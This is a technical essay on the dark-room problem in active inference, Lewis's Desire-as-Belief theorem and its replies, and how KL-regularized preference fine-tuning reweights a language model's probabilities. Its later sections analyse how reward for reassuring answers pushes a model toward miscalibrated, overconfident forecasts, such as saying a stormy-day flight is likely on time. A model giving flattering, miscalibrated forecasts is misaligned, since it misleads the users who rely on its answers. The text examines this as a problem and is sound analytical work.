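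Perhaps people also have optimistic predictions about friends and hikes. Sun and Firestone argue that this makes optimism depend on desire, because an ascetic's optimistic prediction is a day of solitary meditation and someone else's is a feast. They also reject defining optimism in terms of evolution, since the ascetic isn't following evolved drives. Klein had already questioned the link between persistence and fitness in 2018, arguing that evolution requires organisms to reproduce and that the free energy principle barely addresses reproduction.

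Van de Cruys and colleagues reply that explanations that appeal to desire are often circular too. "She gives to charity because she wants to be charitable" explains very little. They also say that once a theorist has specified an organism, its niche and its initial expectations, the rest of its behavior must follow from reducing long-term prediction error. This, they argue, makes the theory testable. That is reasonable, but the initial expectations have to contain the right preferences before the theory can predict that the organism will leave the dark room.

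### Whether curiosity is enough

Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences* (2020), appeal to the value of gaining information instead. An agent that wants to keep prediction error low over a long period has a reason to explore now, even if exploring is surprising at first. Expected free energy accounts for this by subtracting information gain.

Suppose the creature can't tell which of the ten lit scenes it will find outside, but each scene would show it exactly where it is. Going out then gives it an average of 2.30 nats of information, and staying in gives it none. The creature's probabilities serve as its preference prior, and all quantities are in nats.

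| Measure and probabilities | Stay in the room | Go outside |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal, original probabilities | 3.00 | 2.35 |
| Surprisal, after 100 dark moments | 0.17 | 4.15 |
| Expected free energy, original probabilities | 3.00 | 0.05 |
| Expected free energy, after 100 dark moments | 0.17 | 1.84 |

Expected free energy makes the original reply much stronger. It also solves the problem with 20 lit scenes, because having more possible scenes makes each one more surprising and more informative by the same amount. But if the preference prior learns from the dark, the creature still ends up staying there, after 19 dark moments instead of one.

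Information gain also runs out as the creature gets to know its surroundings. In *Active inference: demystified and compared*, Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) put an agent with no preferences on a simulated frozen lake of nine squares, with a Frisbee on one square and a hole in another. It found the Frisbee about half the time and fell into the hole the other half, since it could learn both locations from either event. The same kind of agent with a preference for the Frisbee found it almost every time. Sajid and colleagues note that if the lake never changes, the agent without preferences eventually has nothing left to learn and stops behaving purposefully.

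A later experiment comes close to a real dark room. In *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021) gave agents the information-seeking terms and had them learn preferences by counting what they observed. One environment was a small three-dimensional room with grey walls and colored floor tiles. The agents developed a strong preference for looking at the walls, and those that started next to a wall stayed there even though the tile pattern kept changing. This was partly because the room had few possible states and the agents could already predict it well. On a larger two-dimensional map, agents kept to a small area when the map was constant and explored most when it changed at an intermediate rate.

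So curiosity can delay the dark room outcome without preventing it. The issue doesn't arise in many simulations because the modeler fixes the preferences. Torresan and colleagues leave preference learning to future work.

Sun and Firestone doubt that curiosity explains enough of human behavior. People reread poems they know by heart, and a terminally ill patient may take a long-planned trip even though she has little time left to use what she learns. They also object that Seth and colleagues never say how long the long run is. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain roller coasters and poetry in detail. They regard the free energy principle as a framework for generating testable hypotheses rather than a hypothesis.

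A long horizon also has a practical drawback. In *Predictive Processing*, an unpublished note on the exchange, Klein (2020) says that systems driven by errors can be slow, because a signal that carries little more than "wrong" leaves many alternatives to try. Klein compares this to offering a fussy toddler one food after another. An animal doesn't have time for this kind of trial and error when a lion is approaching.

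### Surprisal under preferences

Most of the dispute goes away if the creature has a forecast and a separate, fixed preference prior. After 100 dark moments, its forecast gives darkness a probability of 84%, so seeing more darkness has a surprisal of 0.17 nats. Under its preference prior, darkness still has a probability of 5% and a surprisal of 3.00 nats, so the creature leaves the room even though it correctly expects the dark.

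This is probably the best way to read the claim that dark rooms are surprising for creatures like us. But "surprising" then means that the creature doesn't prefer darkness, whether or not it predicted the darkness. Surprisal of this kind only restates the preference, so it can't explain why the creature prefers light.

A creature with a single distribution that it could not revise would also try to leave. If the door were locked, though, it would keep assigning a 95% probability to seeing light at the next moment, however long it had been in the dark.

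## The Desire-as-Belief results

Klein's dilemma starts from David Lewis's view that any values can go with any beliefs. Lewis also tried to prove something close to this by using decision theory to refute one account of how beliefs could determine desires. *Desire as Belief* (1988) opens with a philosophy department choosing between two job candidates. One voter is an old friend of the affable Neiss and wants nothing to do with the other candidate, Meane. But Meane is slightly better at philosophy, so the voter picks Meane, believing that this would be good, all things considered.

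The voter seems to act on a belief and against every desire. Lewis replies that some desires are "cold", and that the voter does want to hire the best candidate, but without enthusiasm. An opponent could answer that this cold desire is just the belief that hiring Meane would be good. Lewis's theorem is about whether desires in general could be beliefs about what would be good.

### Value as an average

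Lewis uses the decision theory of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, which describes an agent with two functions. Credence, $C(A)$, is the agent's probability that a proposition $A$ is true. (Active inference also uses the letter C, but for the preference prior.) Value, $V(A)$, is how much the agent would welcome the news that $A$ is true. Most propositions can come true in several ways, some better than others, and the value of the proposition is an average over them. If exactly one of $E_1, E_2, \ldots$ holds, then

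$$V(A) = \sum_i V(A \,\&\, E_i)\, C(E_i \mid A).$$

Suppose the thirsty person isn't sure her tap water is safe. She values a full glass of safe water at 1 and a full glass of unsafe water at 0. If she thinks a full glass has a 60% chance of being safe, its value is 0.6. If a news report raises her estimate to 90%, the value rises to 0.9, although she wants safe water no more than before.

The Desire-as-Belief thesis adds a constraint to this theory. For every proposition $A$ there is another proposition, $G_A$, which states that $A$ is good, and every rational agent has

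$$V(A) = C(G_A).$$

Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, point out how much depends on the order of the quantifiers. A single $G_A$ must satisfy the equation for every rational agent, whatever that agent believes. Values must also lie between 0 and 1, since credences do. The proof doesn't depend on what goodness consists of.

### How learning breaks the equation

Lewis published two refutations. The simpler one comes from *Desire as Belief II* (1996), and Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, gives a clear version of it:

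1. Suppose the thesis is true, so $V(A) = C(G_A)$.
2. The agent learns that $A$ is true. The weights in the averaging rule were already conditional on $A$, so they don't change. If the values of fully specified possibilities don't change either, $V(A)$ stays the same. This is the Invariance assumption.
3. The thesis must still hold after the agent has learned $A$. The agent's credence in $G_A$ is now $C(G_A \mid A)$, so $V(A) = C(G_A \mid A)$.
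4. Therefore $C(G_A \mid A) = C(G_A)$. Learning that $A$ is true can never be evidence about whether $A$ is good.
5. But an agent whose credences satisfy this equation can stop satisfying it by learning something else.

For the thirsty person, let $A$ be "the glass is full", which she thinks would be good if and only if the water is safe. Her credences are:

| | Full would be good | Full would not be good |
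|---|---|---|
| Glass full | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Glass empty | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Her credence that a full glass would be good is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Given that the glass is full, her credence is also 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, so the equation holds.

Her flatmate has checked both the glass and the water, and promised to leave a note if and only if the glass is empty and the water is unsafe. There is no note, so she learns "the glass is full, or a full glass would be good", which rules out the bottom right cell. The other three cells add up to 0.8, so her credence that a full glass would be good rises to 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Her credence in this conditional on the glass being full stays at 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, because the missing note doesn't rule out any case in which the glass is full.

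The averaging rule keeps the value of a full glass at 0.6, but the thesis now requires 0.75. If she then sees that the glass is full, the thesis requires 0.6 again, so finding the glass full would make her value a full glass less. Hájek and Pettit note that weakening the thesis to near-equality or proportionality doesn't help, because the two sides can differ greatly. If she had instead learned only that the glass did not contain safe water, the two credences would be further apart, at 0.43 and 0.

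The problem doesn't depend on unrealistic examples like these notes. *Doing What Is Best* (Piller 2000) gives the example of John, who comes to a party only when he is in a good mood, in which case the party will be a success. John's arrival is therefore evidence that his arrival is good, which the Desire-as-Belief thesis rules out.

### The 1988 proof

The original proof uses Jeffrey conditionalization, a form of Bayesian updating for evidence that changes the probability of some proposition $E$ without making it certain. Suppose the probability of $E$ moves to $x$. The agent's credence in $G_A$ becomes

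$$x\,C(G_A \mid E) + (1-x)\,C(G_A \mid \text{not-}E),$$

which is a straight line in $x$. The value of $A$ follows a different rule. Its weights are conditional on $A$, so it is one linear function of $x$ divided by another. The two can agree for every $x$ only if $E$ is irrelevant to whether $A$ is true or makes no difference to how desirable $A$ is.

Piller retells an example by the philosopher Huw Price, in which a greedy heir will inherit Aunt Agatha's fortune if she dies next year, provided there is no recession. Agatha intends to stay alive if there is a recession. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that her chance of dying is 0.2 in a recession and 0.6 otherwise. If the heir gives a recession a probability of 0.5, the heir's credence that her death would be good is also 0.5. But the value of her death is 0.75, because her dying would be a sign that there is no recession. If the probability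 of a recession drops to 0.2, the credence rises to 0.8 and the value to 0.92.

The thesis therefore implies that no evidence can change both how likely something is and how much a rational agent wants it. In Lewis's counterexample, which uses characters from *The Pirates of Penzance*, Stanley has often escaped the pirates' anger by claiming to be an orphan, and Frederic discovers that this is a lie. Frederic now thinks the pirates will probably find out and be angry, and he also thinks Stanley deserves their anger.

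### Replies that change the thesis

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, rejects the equation between value and credence. Broome thinks that a rational agent wants something to the extent that it expects good from it:

$$V(A) = \sum_g g \; C(\text{the world is good to degree } g \mid A).$$

The probabilities are conditional on $A$, as they are in Jeffrey's averaging rule. Suppose the world has goodness 1 when the glass is full of safe water and 0 when it is full of unsafe water. A full glass then has a value of 0.6 both before and after the thirsty person notices that there is no note. Broome says people on both sides of the debate can accept this, and that they disagree only about whether desires ultimately determine which worlds are good.

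*A triviality result for the "Desire by Necessity" thesis* (Nissan-Rozen, 2015) proves that this version, which Lewis called "Desire by Necessity", can hold together with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases. According to *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* (Campbell, 2017), Lewis did not try to refute a version in which goodness is objective and the same for everyone. Lewis called that version "comparatively simple and unproblematic", but it requires rational agents with the same beliefs to have the same desires, which few Humeans would accept.

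Price replied by replacing $C(G_A)$ in the thesis with $C(G_A \mid A)$, which avoids the problem at step 4. Piller objects that, under this version, people who believe this is the best possible world would give the maximum value both to an event and to its not happening, since they think whatever happens will be good. Campbell also mentions Ruth Weintraub and Daskal among critics who think that Lewis's formulation was never a plausible version of the opposing view, and that his proof doesn't apply to better versions.

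Hájek and Pettit keep the equation but let $G_A$ change with the agent's credences and values. When the missing note raises the thirsty person's credence that the water is safe, "a full glass is good" can come to express a different proposition whose probability is still 0.6. The proof then no longer applies, because it requires $G_A$ to stay the same proposition. Lewis had anticipated this move and thought it too easy, since for almost any degree of desire, some proposition has a matching probability.

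Hájek and Pettit respond that some established theories of ethics make the content of evaluative words depend on the speaker. If "good" means "I approve of it", its content varies from person to person. Likewise, if the right action is the one that maximizes the good the agent expects, what counts as right depends on the agent's credences. A well-known difficulty is that two people who say "it's good" and "it isn't" would then not contradict each other. Hájek and Pettit suggest that the two can still have something to argue about if both assume that people with the same information should have the same attitudes.

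Piller thinks that a sound version of Lewis's argument would also rule out reasoning that Lewis's own decision theory needs people to be capable of. Someone who wants to satisfy her own desires, and concludes after reflection that walking to the tap would do this best, ought to want to walk to the tap. This seems to link a belief to a desire. Piller's solution is to treat degrees of goodness as expectations. Evidence then changes which degree of goodness the belief is about, much as someone who becomes less confident of rain also changes her belief about how confident she is.

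### Replies about learning and Invariance

Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, argue against step 2. In Jeffrey's theory, as usually interpreted, value measures the difference that a proposition's truth would make relative to what the agent already expects. A proposition that is certain to be true makes no difference, so its value is neutral. People who are sure they will survive the day aren't excited to learn that they will. The value of anything good therefore shrinks toward neutral as it becomes more likely, which violates Invariance. Stefánsson (2014), in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*, had already argued that Invariance conflicts with Jeffrey's theory.

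Whether seeing that the glass is full changes the value of a full glass depends on the scale. Before the thirsty person looks, a full glass is worth 0.6 to her and has a probability of 0.5. If an empty glass is worth 0, she expects a value of 0.3, so finding a full glass would be an improvement of 0.3. Once she has seen that it is full, its value on the original scale is still 0.6, but the improvement is zero. Lewis's assumption fits the original scale, and Bradley and Stefánsson's objection fits the improvement. But if her belief that a full glass is good had to match the improvement, she would become less convinced of it on seeing that she had one. That makes sense only if "good" means something like "better than I already expected", whose content changes with her beliefs.

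Lewis defended Invariance by arguing that a fully specified possibility already includes a hypothesis about what is good. If pain were the only good and everyone were about to suffer forever, Lewis says, that would be good, however unlikely it is that pain is good. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that this argument requires propositions that describe their own goodness, and that accepting the thesis doesn't commit anyone to such propositions.

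They don't defend the original thesis, though. They imagine an agent whose two friends, Ann and Bob, have fallen off a boat. The agent is nearly certain that saving Ann would be good, so by the thesis the value of saving her is nearly 1. Saving both is about twice as valuable as saving one, so the agent's credence that saving both is good would have to be nearly 2, but credences can't exceed 1. With six friends overboard, and saving all six worth six times as much as saving one, the agent could be no more than one-sixth confident that saving any particular friend would be good. The thesis therefore needs degrees of goodness. They show that a thesis with degrees of goodness can be consistent with Jeffrey's theory if the propositions about goodness change their content as the agent learns. Their position is close to Hájek and Pettit's, although Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's argument and they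 think it is unsound.

In *Desire-as-belief revisited*, Bradley and List (2009) show that the thesis and Invariance can both be true if facts and values are independent. They divide each possible world into a factual part and an evaluative part, and restrict learning to factual propositions. The missing note then doesn't count as legitimate evidence, because it supports a mixture of fact and value. This works mathematically, but the restriction is heavy, since ordinary facts can bear on values. Whether a full glass is good, for example, may depend on whether the water is safe. Bradley and List think the least objectionable version applies the thesis only to complete descriptions of the facts, which would already settle whether the water is safe.

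Campbell argues that the four-cell table misrepresents the thesis because, if the thesis is true, the credence that $A$ is good must equal the probability that something good happens given $A$. A full glass being good is then not a separate region of the table, and conditioning on $A$ a second time changes nothing. But the thesis requires "$A$ is good" to be a proposition, true or false in each possible world, and any proposition can be cross-tabulated with $A$. Lewis had also argued in 1976 that no proposition can have a probability that always equals a given conditional probability. Campbell accepts that Lewis could use that result against the thesis but says that it's controversial and would be a different argument. Campbell's reply therefore seems to leave the case against the thesis about as strong as before.

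Other replies question whether a rational agent would update in the way the proof requires. Williams doubts that an agent could always learn a proposition without also revising its views about what is good. As Piller reports, Graham Oddie compares propositions about goodness to "it is raining", which can be false on Monday and true on Tuesday. Ordinary conditionalization can't handle this change, because it never lowers a credence of 1 or raises a credence of 0.

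Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, suggest causal decision theory as one of three possible ways to avoid the result. Causal decision theory weights outcomes by how likely the agent would be to bring them about by making $A$ true, so learning $A$ can change the weights and step 2 fails. Williams rebuilds the proof for several versions of causal decision theory, using objective chances in place of credences. One version avoids the rebuilt proof, but Williams has independent objections to that version. Bradley and Stefánsson's example of the drowning friends also applies to the simple causal thesis.

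### What carries over to preference priors

Lewis's theorem doesn't apply directly to active inference. The theorem concerns the claim that an agent values a full glass as much as it believes a full glass to be good, whereas active inference equates the value of an outcome with the logarithm of its probability. None of these philosophers discusses active inference, so the argument that follows is an extrapolation from their results.

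What carries over is that a quantity can't obey conditionalization and also stay tied to a fixed set of values as evidence comes in. Suppose that an agent has one distribution $P$ and that the difference in value between a full glass and an empty one is the logarithm of their probability ratio. After evidence $E$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log_2 \frac{P(\text{full} \mid E)}{P(\text{empty} \mid E)} = \log_2 \frac{P(\text{full})}{P(\text{empty})} + \log_2 \frac{P(E \mid \text{full})}{P(E \mid \text{empty})}.$$

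The thirsty person's 99/1 preference for a full glass is a gap of 6.63 bits. The silence after she nudged the desk was eight times as likely with an empty glass as with a full one, so the last term is −3 bits and the gap shrinks to 3.63 bits. She is as thirsty as before, but evidence that the glass is empty has made her want a full one less. If she looks inside and is certain the glass is empty, a full glass has a probability of zero and a value of minus infinity.

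The gap stays the same only when the evidence is equally likely whether the glass is full or empty, and so doesn't help tell which it is. A defender could say that people's desires sometimes adapt to what they can get, but the formula makes them adapt to all relevant evidence by an amount that depends only on how strong the evidence is, so thirst plays no part in the change.

This argument is simpler than Lewis's, but it assumes that the agent's preference between the two outcomes should stay fixed, which Lewis doesn't need to assume. It requires no propositions about goodness, so the indexical reply doesn't apply. An equivalent reply would be to let the relationship between probability and value change after each observation, but the agent would then need a separate record of what it values to know how to change that relationship.

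Log probability differs from Jeffrey's value in two other ways. First, in Jeffrey's theory, as Bradley and Stefánsson interpret it, the value of something good moves toward neutral as it becomes more probable, whereas its log probability always rises. Second, Jeffrey's theory gives "a full glass" a value between those of a cold full glass and a warm one, because it averages the values of the alternatives. Log probability ranks "a full glass" above both, because the probabilities of the alternatives add.

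Neither difference matters if log preferred probability gives the values of fully specified outcomes only, and a separate forecast supplies the weights. The first term of expected free energy meets this condition, since with its sign reversed it is Jeffrey's averaging rule with the forecast as the credence. The agent conditions the forecast on evidence but leaves the preference prior alone, so the value gap between a full and an empty glass stays at 6.63 bits. The extrapolated argument therefore counts against optimistic predictions that the agent updates on evidence and preference priors that it learns by counting observations, but not against versions of active inference that keep a fixed preference prior.

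### Trading probability against value

Jeffrey's theory needs both functions because credence alone doesn't determine which possibilities are good, and the values of fully specified possibilities don't determine how likely each one is. But someone who knew the values of all propositions, including less specific ones, could recover the probabilities. If a full glass of safe water has value 1, a full glass of unsafe water has value 0 and a full glass of water has value 0.6, the chance that a full glass is safe must be 60%. So one function can contain both beliefs and preferences, but it isn't a probability distribution, and the probabilities can be recovered from it only when the values differ.

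Abram Demski, in *Probability is Real, and Value is Complex*, takes a similar view of the Jeffrey-Bolker framework. Demski finds it practical to think of agents as having expected values for everything, without an underlying utility function.

An agent's preferences between propositions don't settle its probabilities and values completely. Hájek and Pettit point out that several pairs of functions can represent the same agent equally well. Start with values whose overall average is zero and choose a number $\lambda$. Then

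$$C'(A) = C(A)\,\big(1 + \lambda V(A)\big), \qquad V'(A) = \frac{V(A)}{1 + \lambda V(A)}$$

describe the same preferences, as long as $1 + \lambda V(A)$ is positive for every proposition. The product of probability and value is the same in both descriptions. The order of the values is also the same, since $v/(1+\lambda v)$ rises whenever $v$ does.

When $\lambda$ is positive, good outcomes become more probable. Suppose the thirsty person thinks that she is equally likely to stay in her chair or go to the kitchen tap, with a 20% chance of a full glass if she stays and 95% if she goes. A full glass is one unit better than an empty one. Subtracting the average of 0.575 and setting $\lambda = 1$ gives these two descriptions of her:

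| | Original | With $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a full glass if she stays | 20% | 46% |
| Chance of a full glass at the tap | 95% | 98% |
| Value of a full glass | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Value of an empty glass | −0.58 | −1.35 |
| Value of staying | −0.38 | −0.60 |
| Value of going to the tap | 0.38 | 0.27 |

In the right-hand column, she is more optimistic but minds an empty glass more. She ranks every proposition in the same order and still goes to the tap. The two descriptions still give the same preferences after she conditions on evidence. A commenter on Demski's post suggested the name "rosy probability measure" for probabilities that give extra weight to good outcomes.

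The trade works in this example only while $\lambda$ is below about 1.74, because above that an empty glass would have a negative probability. At $\lambda = 1.7$ she gives herself a 95% chance of a full glass even if she stays in her chair, and an empty glass has a value of about −26. This closely resembles the optimistic version of active inference, but she still has a separate value function, and without it she would have little reason to get up.

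The freedom exists because Jeffrey's theory considers only preferences between events. Demski contrasts Jeffrey's theory with that of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in which agents compare arbitrary gambles. If those gambles come with stated probabilities, nobody can reweight the probabilities to suit the agent. A related ambiguity arises when researchers try to infer a reward function from a fine-tuned language model's probabilities. The Desire-as-Belief thesis is affected too. Hájek and Pettit note that if credence in goodness equals value in one description of an agent, there are equally valid descriptions in which it doesn't.

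So we can't tell from the thirsty person's choices whether she is realistic or an optimist who dreads disappointment, but we can tell from her forecasts if she states them or someone can read them directly. If the glass on her desk is full one day in five, a forecast of 20% is calibrated and 46% is not.

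## How preference fine-tuning reweights predictions

Suppose someone asks a language model whether their flight will leave on time on a stormy day. The base model gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, which is accurate because three in ten such flights leave on time. Graders find "yes" more reassuring, so the reward model scores it 1 and "no" 0. If preference fine-tuning works perfectly, the new probability of "yes" follows from the old probability, the two rewards and the strength of the KL penalty.

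### The tilting formula

For a given prompt, let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the reference model gives to output $y$, $r(y)$ the reward for that output, and $\pi$ the model in training. The standard objective, expected reward minus the KL penalty, is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

A larger $\beta$ means that the model needs more reward to justify moving the same distance. Logarithms are natural here, so divergences are in nats. The optimum is the reference model's distribution with each probability multiplied by the exponential of the scaled reward:

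$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why this is the optimum, take the logarithm of the formula and solve for the reward, which gives $r(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta \ln Z$. Substituting this into the objective cancels the reference model and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

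The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives an equivalent proof and points out that the identity also holds for networks that can't represent $\pi^*$. For those networks, maximizing the objective means minimizing this divergence.

With $\beta = 0.5$, the weight on "yes" is $0.3 \times e^2 = 2.22$ and the weight on "no" stays at 0.7. The tuned probability of "yes" is therefore 2.22/2.92, or 0.76. The objective is then 0.54, compared with 0.30 for the untuned model and 0.40 for always answering "yes".

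As a forecast, 0.76 is bad. The added log loss is

$$0.3 \ln \frac{0.3}{0.76} + 0.7 \ln \frac{0.7}{0.24} = 0.47 \text{ nats},$$

which raises the total from 0.61 to 1.08 nats. A forecaster who always said 50% would score 0.69. The damage depends heavily on $\beta$:

| β | Tuned probability of "yes" | Added log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
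| 0.1 | 0.9999 | 5.80 |

The KL penalty is a weak safeguard against this because it averages over the tuned model's outputs. No matter how sure the model becomes of "yes", the divergence in the penalty can't exceed $-\ln 0.3 = 1.20$ nats. The added log loss has no upper limit because it averages over actual flight outcomes.

### Reward as evidence

The tilting formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, in which a posterior is proportional to a prior times a likelihood. Korbak and colleagues treat the base model as the prior and $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ as the likelihood. They draw on control as inference, a framework that treats choosing an action as working out what an agent probably did, given that it succeeded. The framework adds a yes-or-no variable for success, and the reward sets each output's probability of success. In their example, the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive.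 Fine-tuning then aims for the base model's distribution over texts, given that the text is inoffensive.

A probability can't exceed one, so this reading only works if the scaled reward is at most zero. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) therefore subtracts a constant from every reward. The constant cancels in the tilting formula, so the optimum doesn't change. In the flight example, subtracting 1 makes the scaled rewards 0 for "yes" and −2 for "no", which correspond to success probabilities of 1 and 0.135.

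If a grader approves every "yes" and 13.5% of the "no" answers, it approves 39.5% of what the base model writes, and 76% of the approved answers are "yes". So 0.76 is a correct probability that an approved answer is "yes", but it is wrong as the probability that the flight leaves on time, because this grader's approval carries no information about the flight.

In this reading, $\beta$ sets the strength of the evidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that a strong penalty makes the update modest, while a very weak one amounts to taking the observation as nearly certain. The interpretation is still in use, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same equivalence for the sequences of states an agent passes through.

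Economists use almost the same calculation to model self-deception. *Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking* (2023) models a decision-maker who chooses beliefs that maximize subjective utility minus a penalty for departing from prior beliefs. One possible penalty is the KL divergence. The best beliefs shift probability toward states with high utility. Whether this is wishful thinking depends on whether the probabilities describe something the decision-maker can choose. Someone choosing between outputs may reasonably favor those with high reward, but someone forecasting whether a flight will leave on time can't choose when it leaves. When a language model answers "yes" to a question about the flight, it is choosing an output, but the person who asked will read the answer as a forecast.

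### Comparison with a preference prior

Each term in the tilting formula has a rough counterpart in active inference:

| | Preference fine-tuning | Active inference with a preference prior |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Reference model's probability of each output | Predicted outcomes of each plan |
| Value | Reward divided by β | Log preferred probability |
| Value as a probability | Likelihood of success, given an output | Prior over observations |
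| Target | Reference probability times exponentiated reward | Preference prior alone |
| What optimization changes | The model's output probabilities | The choice of plan |

The targets differ most. A preference prior defined by the flight rewards alone would be 88% "yes" and 12% "no". The fine-tuning target also includes the reference model's forecast of 30% "yes" and 70% "no", which lowers "yes" to 76%. The two targets would match only if the reference model gave every output equal probability.

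Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, trace the difference between the two frameworks to where each puts value. In their account, active inference biases the agent's own model toward outcomes the agent values, while control as inference attaches value to an extra variable and leaves the model of the world unbiased. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) summarizes the difference by saying that active inference encodes goals through priors and control as inference encodes them through conditioning. This description of active inference fits the optimistic version better than the version with a separate preference prior.

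Korbak and colleagues start from a framework that separates beliefs from goals. Fine-tuning then stores the product of the two in the network's weights, so someone who receives only the tuned model gets a single distribution.

Control as inference also lacks active inference's reward for information gain. Millidge and colleagues point out that it only encourages randomness. The KL penalty does the same, since part of it rewards spreading probability over many outputs.

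### When a belief survives

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare two outputs at a time, which makes $Z$ cancel:

$$\ln \frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \ln \frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

If "yes" and "no" earn the same reward, tilting doesn't change their odds, whatever the value of $\beta$. Tilting therefore preserves a belief when the reward doesn't depend on the answer.

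This condition is stricter than it looks, because real answers contain more than one word. Suppose graders ignore whether the answer is "yes" or "no" and give a reward of 1 for a cheerful tone and 0 otherwise. The reference model is cheerful in 60% of its "yes" answers and 20% of its "no" answers. Fine-tuning with $\beta = 0.5$ then raises the probability of "yes" from 0.30 to 0.48. To preserve the belief, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ must be the same for the reference model's "yes" answers as for its "no" answers.

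Rewarding correct answers also fails the condition. Suppose the graders wait to see whether the flight leaves on time, then give 1 to the correct answer and 0 to the other. If the model can't tell punctual flights from late ones, "yes" earns 0.3 on average and "no" earns 0.7. The tuned probability of "yes" falls to 0.16, so a well-calibrated model becomes overconfident even though no one prefers good news.

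Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, want a model to know about a misconception that half of people hold, but not to assert it half the time. The formula allows this because it applies to each prompt separately. A reward can make the misconception an unlikely answer to a factual question without changing the model's estimate, when asked, of how many people believe it. But a network uses the same weights for both prompts, so in practice training can change that estimate too.

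### Recovering the reward

The tuned probability of 0.76 doesn't show how much of it came from the base model. The base model could have given "yes" a probability of 0.30, with a reward 1 higher for "yes" than for "no". It could also have given "yes" 0.76 with equal rewards, or 0.95 with a reward 0.90 lower for "yes" than for "no". In general, any reference model that gives every output some probability can be turned into the same tuned model with suitable rewards. Jeffrey's decision theory allows a similar trade between probability and value.

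Comparing the tuned model with the reference model removes the ambiguity. The logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, multiplied by $\beta$, is

$$0.5 \ln \frac{0.76}{0.30} = 0.465 \text{ for "yes"}, \qquad 0.5 \ln \frac{0.24}{0.70} = -0.535 \text{ for "no"}.$$

The difference is 1, the same as the original difference in reward. Each individual reward is too low by the constant $\beta \ln Z = 0.535$, and adding it gives the original 1 and 0.

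Direct preference optimization relies on this relationship. Rafailov and colleagues assume that the probability that a person prefers one output to another is a logistic function of the difference in reward. If the reward for "yes" were higher by 1, people would prefer it 73% of the time. Developers write this probability in terms of the ratios above, and the unknown constant cancels because only the difference in reward matters. They then adjust the model to fit people's recorded choices.

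*Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model Is Secretly a Reward Model* states that "the policy network represents both the language model and the (implicit) reward". This is true in the sense that one set of weights is enough to generate the preferred behavior. Separating the language model from the reward requires the reference model, which some designs keep for this reason.

The constant in the recovered reward differs for each prompt, so the ratio can't show whether graders liked an answer to one question more than an answer to another. Someone who doesn't know $\beta$ can recover the reward differences only up to a common scale. If training stopped before reaching the optimum, the ratio gives the reward for which the tuned model is optimal, which may differ from the one graders supplied.

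### Optima that are already concentrated

GX-Chen and colleagues show that even the exact optimum under a KL penalty can put nearly all its probability on a few outputs, although developers often rely on the penalty to keep a model's outputs varied. If the reference model finds two outputs equally likely, a reward difference of 0.1 with $\beta = 0.001$, a commonly used value, makes the better one more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. Graders may hardly notice a difference that small, and noise in the reward model could produce it.

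A rare output can overtake a common one only if its reward is high enough for the value of $\beta$. In the flight example, "yes" overtakes "no" once $\beta$ drops below 1.18. When the rewards are equal, the rare output never overtakes the common one. For example, if two correct proofs have the same reward and the reference model gives one 15 times the probability of the other, the optimum keeps that ratio however weak the penalty is.

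GX-Chen and colleagues regard this second result as a defect because they want varied solutions. They adjust the rewards to make all good answers about equally likely. For a forecaster, however, the second result is the right behavior because it preserves the base model's odds, which their adjustment would remove.

### Collapse beyond the optimum

In one experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a language model with three billion parameters to write either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the correct format. Across several values of $\beta$ and several random seeds, the model ended up giving only one answer in all but one of the ordinary runs. That answer was usually 1, which the base model already favored. When the rewards are equal, the optimum keeps the base model's odds, so these runs went past the optimum unless those odds were already extreme.

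Dymetman offers one explanation, using a reward of 1 for valid outputs and 0 for invalid ones. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the ideal optimum approaches the base model conditioned on validity. Invalid outputs disappear, and the valid ones keep their relative probabilities. But a real network might not be able to represent this distribution, and when the penalty is weak, even a small gain in validity outweighs a large loss of variety.

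Dymetman illustrated this with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, which counted as valid if the first and last tokens matched. In the tuned model, the third token depended only on the second, not the first. The model could still produce valid sequences reliably by repeating one token. At $\beta = 0.2$ it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it put 97% on 000 alone. The ideal optimum would have put about 49% on the other six valid sequences.

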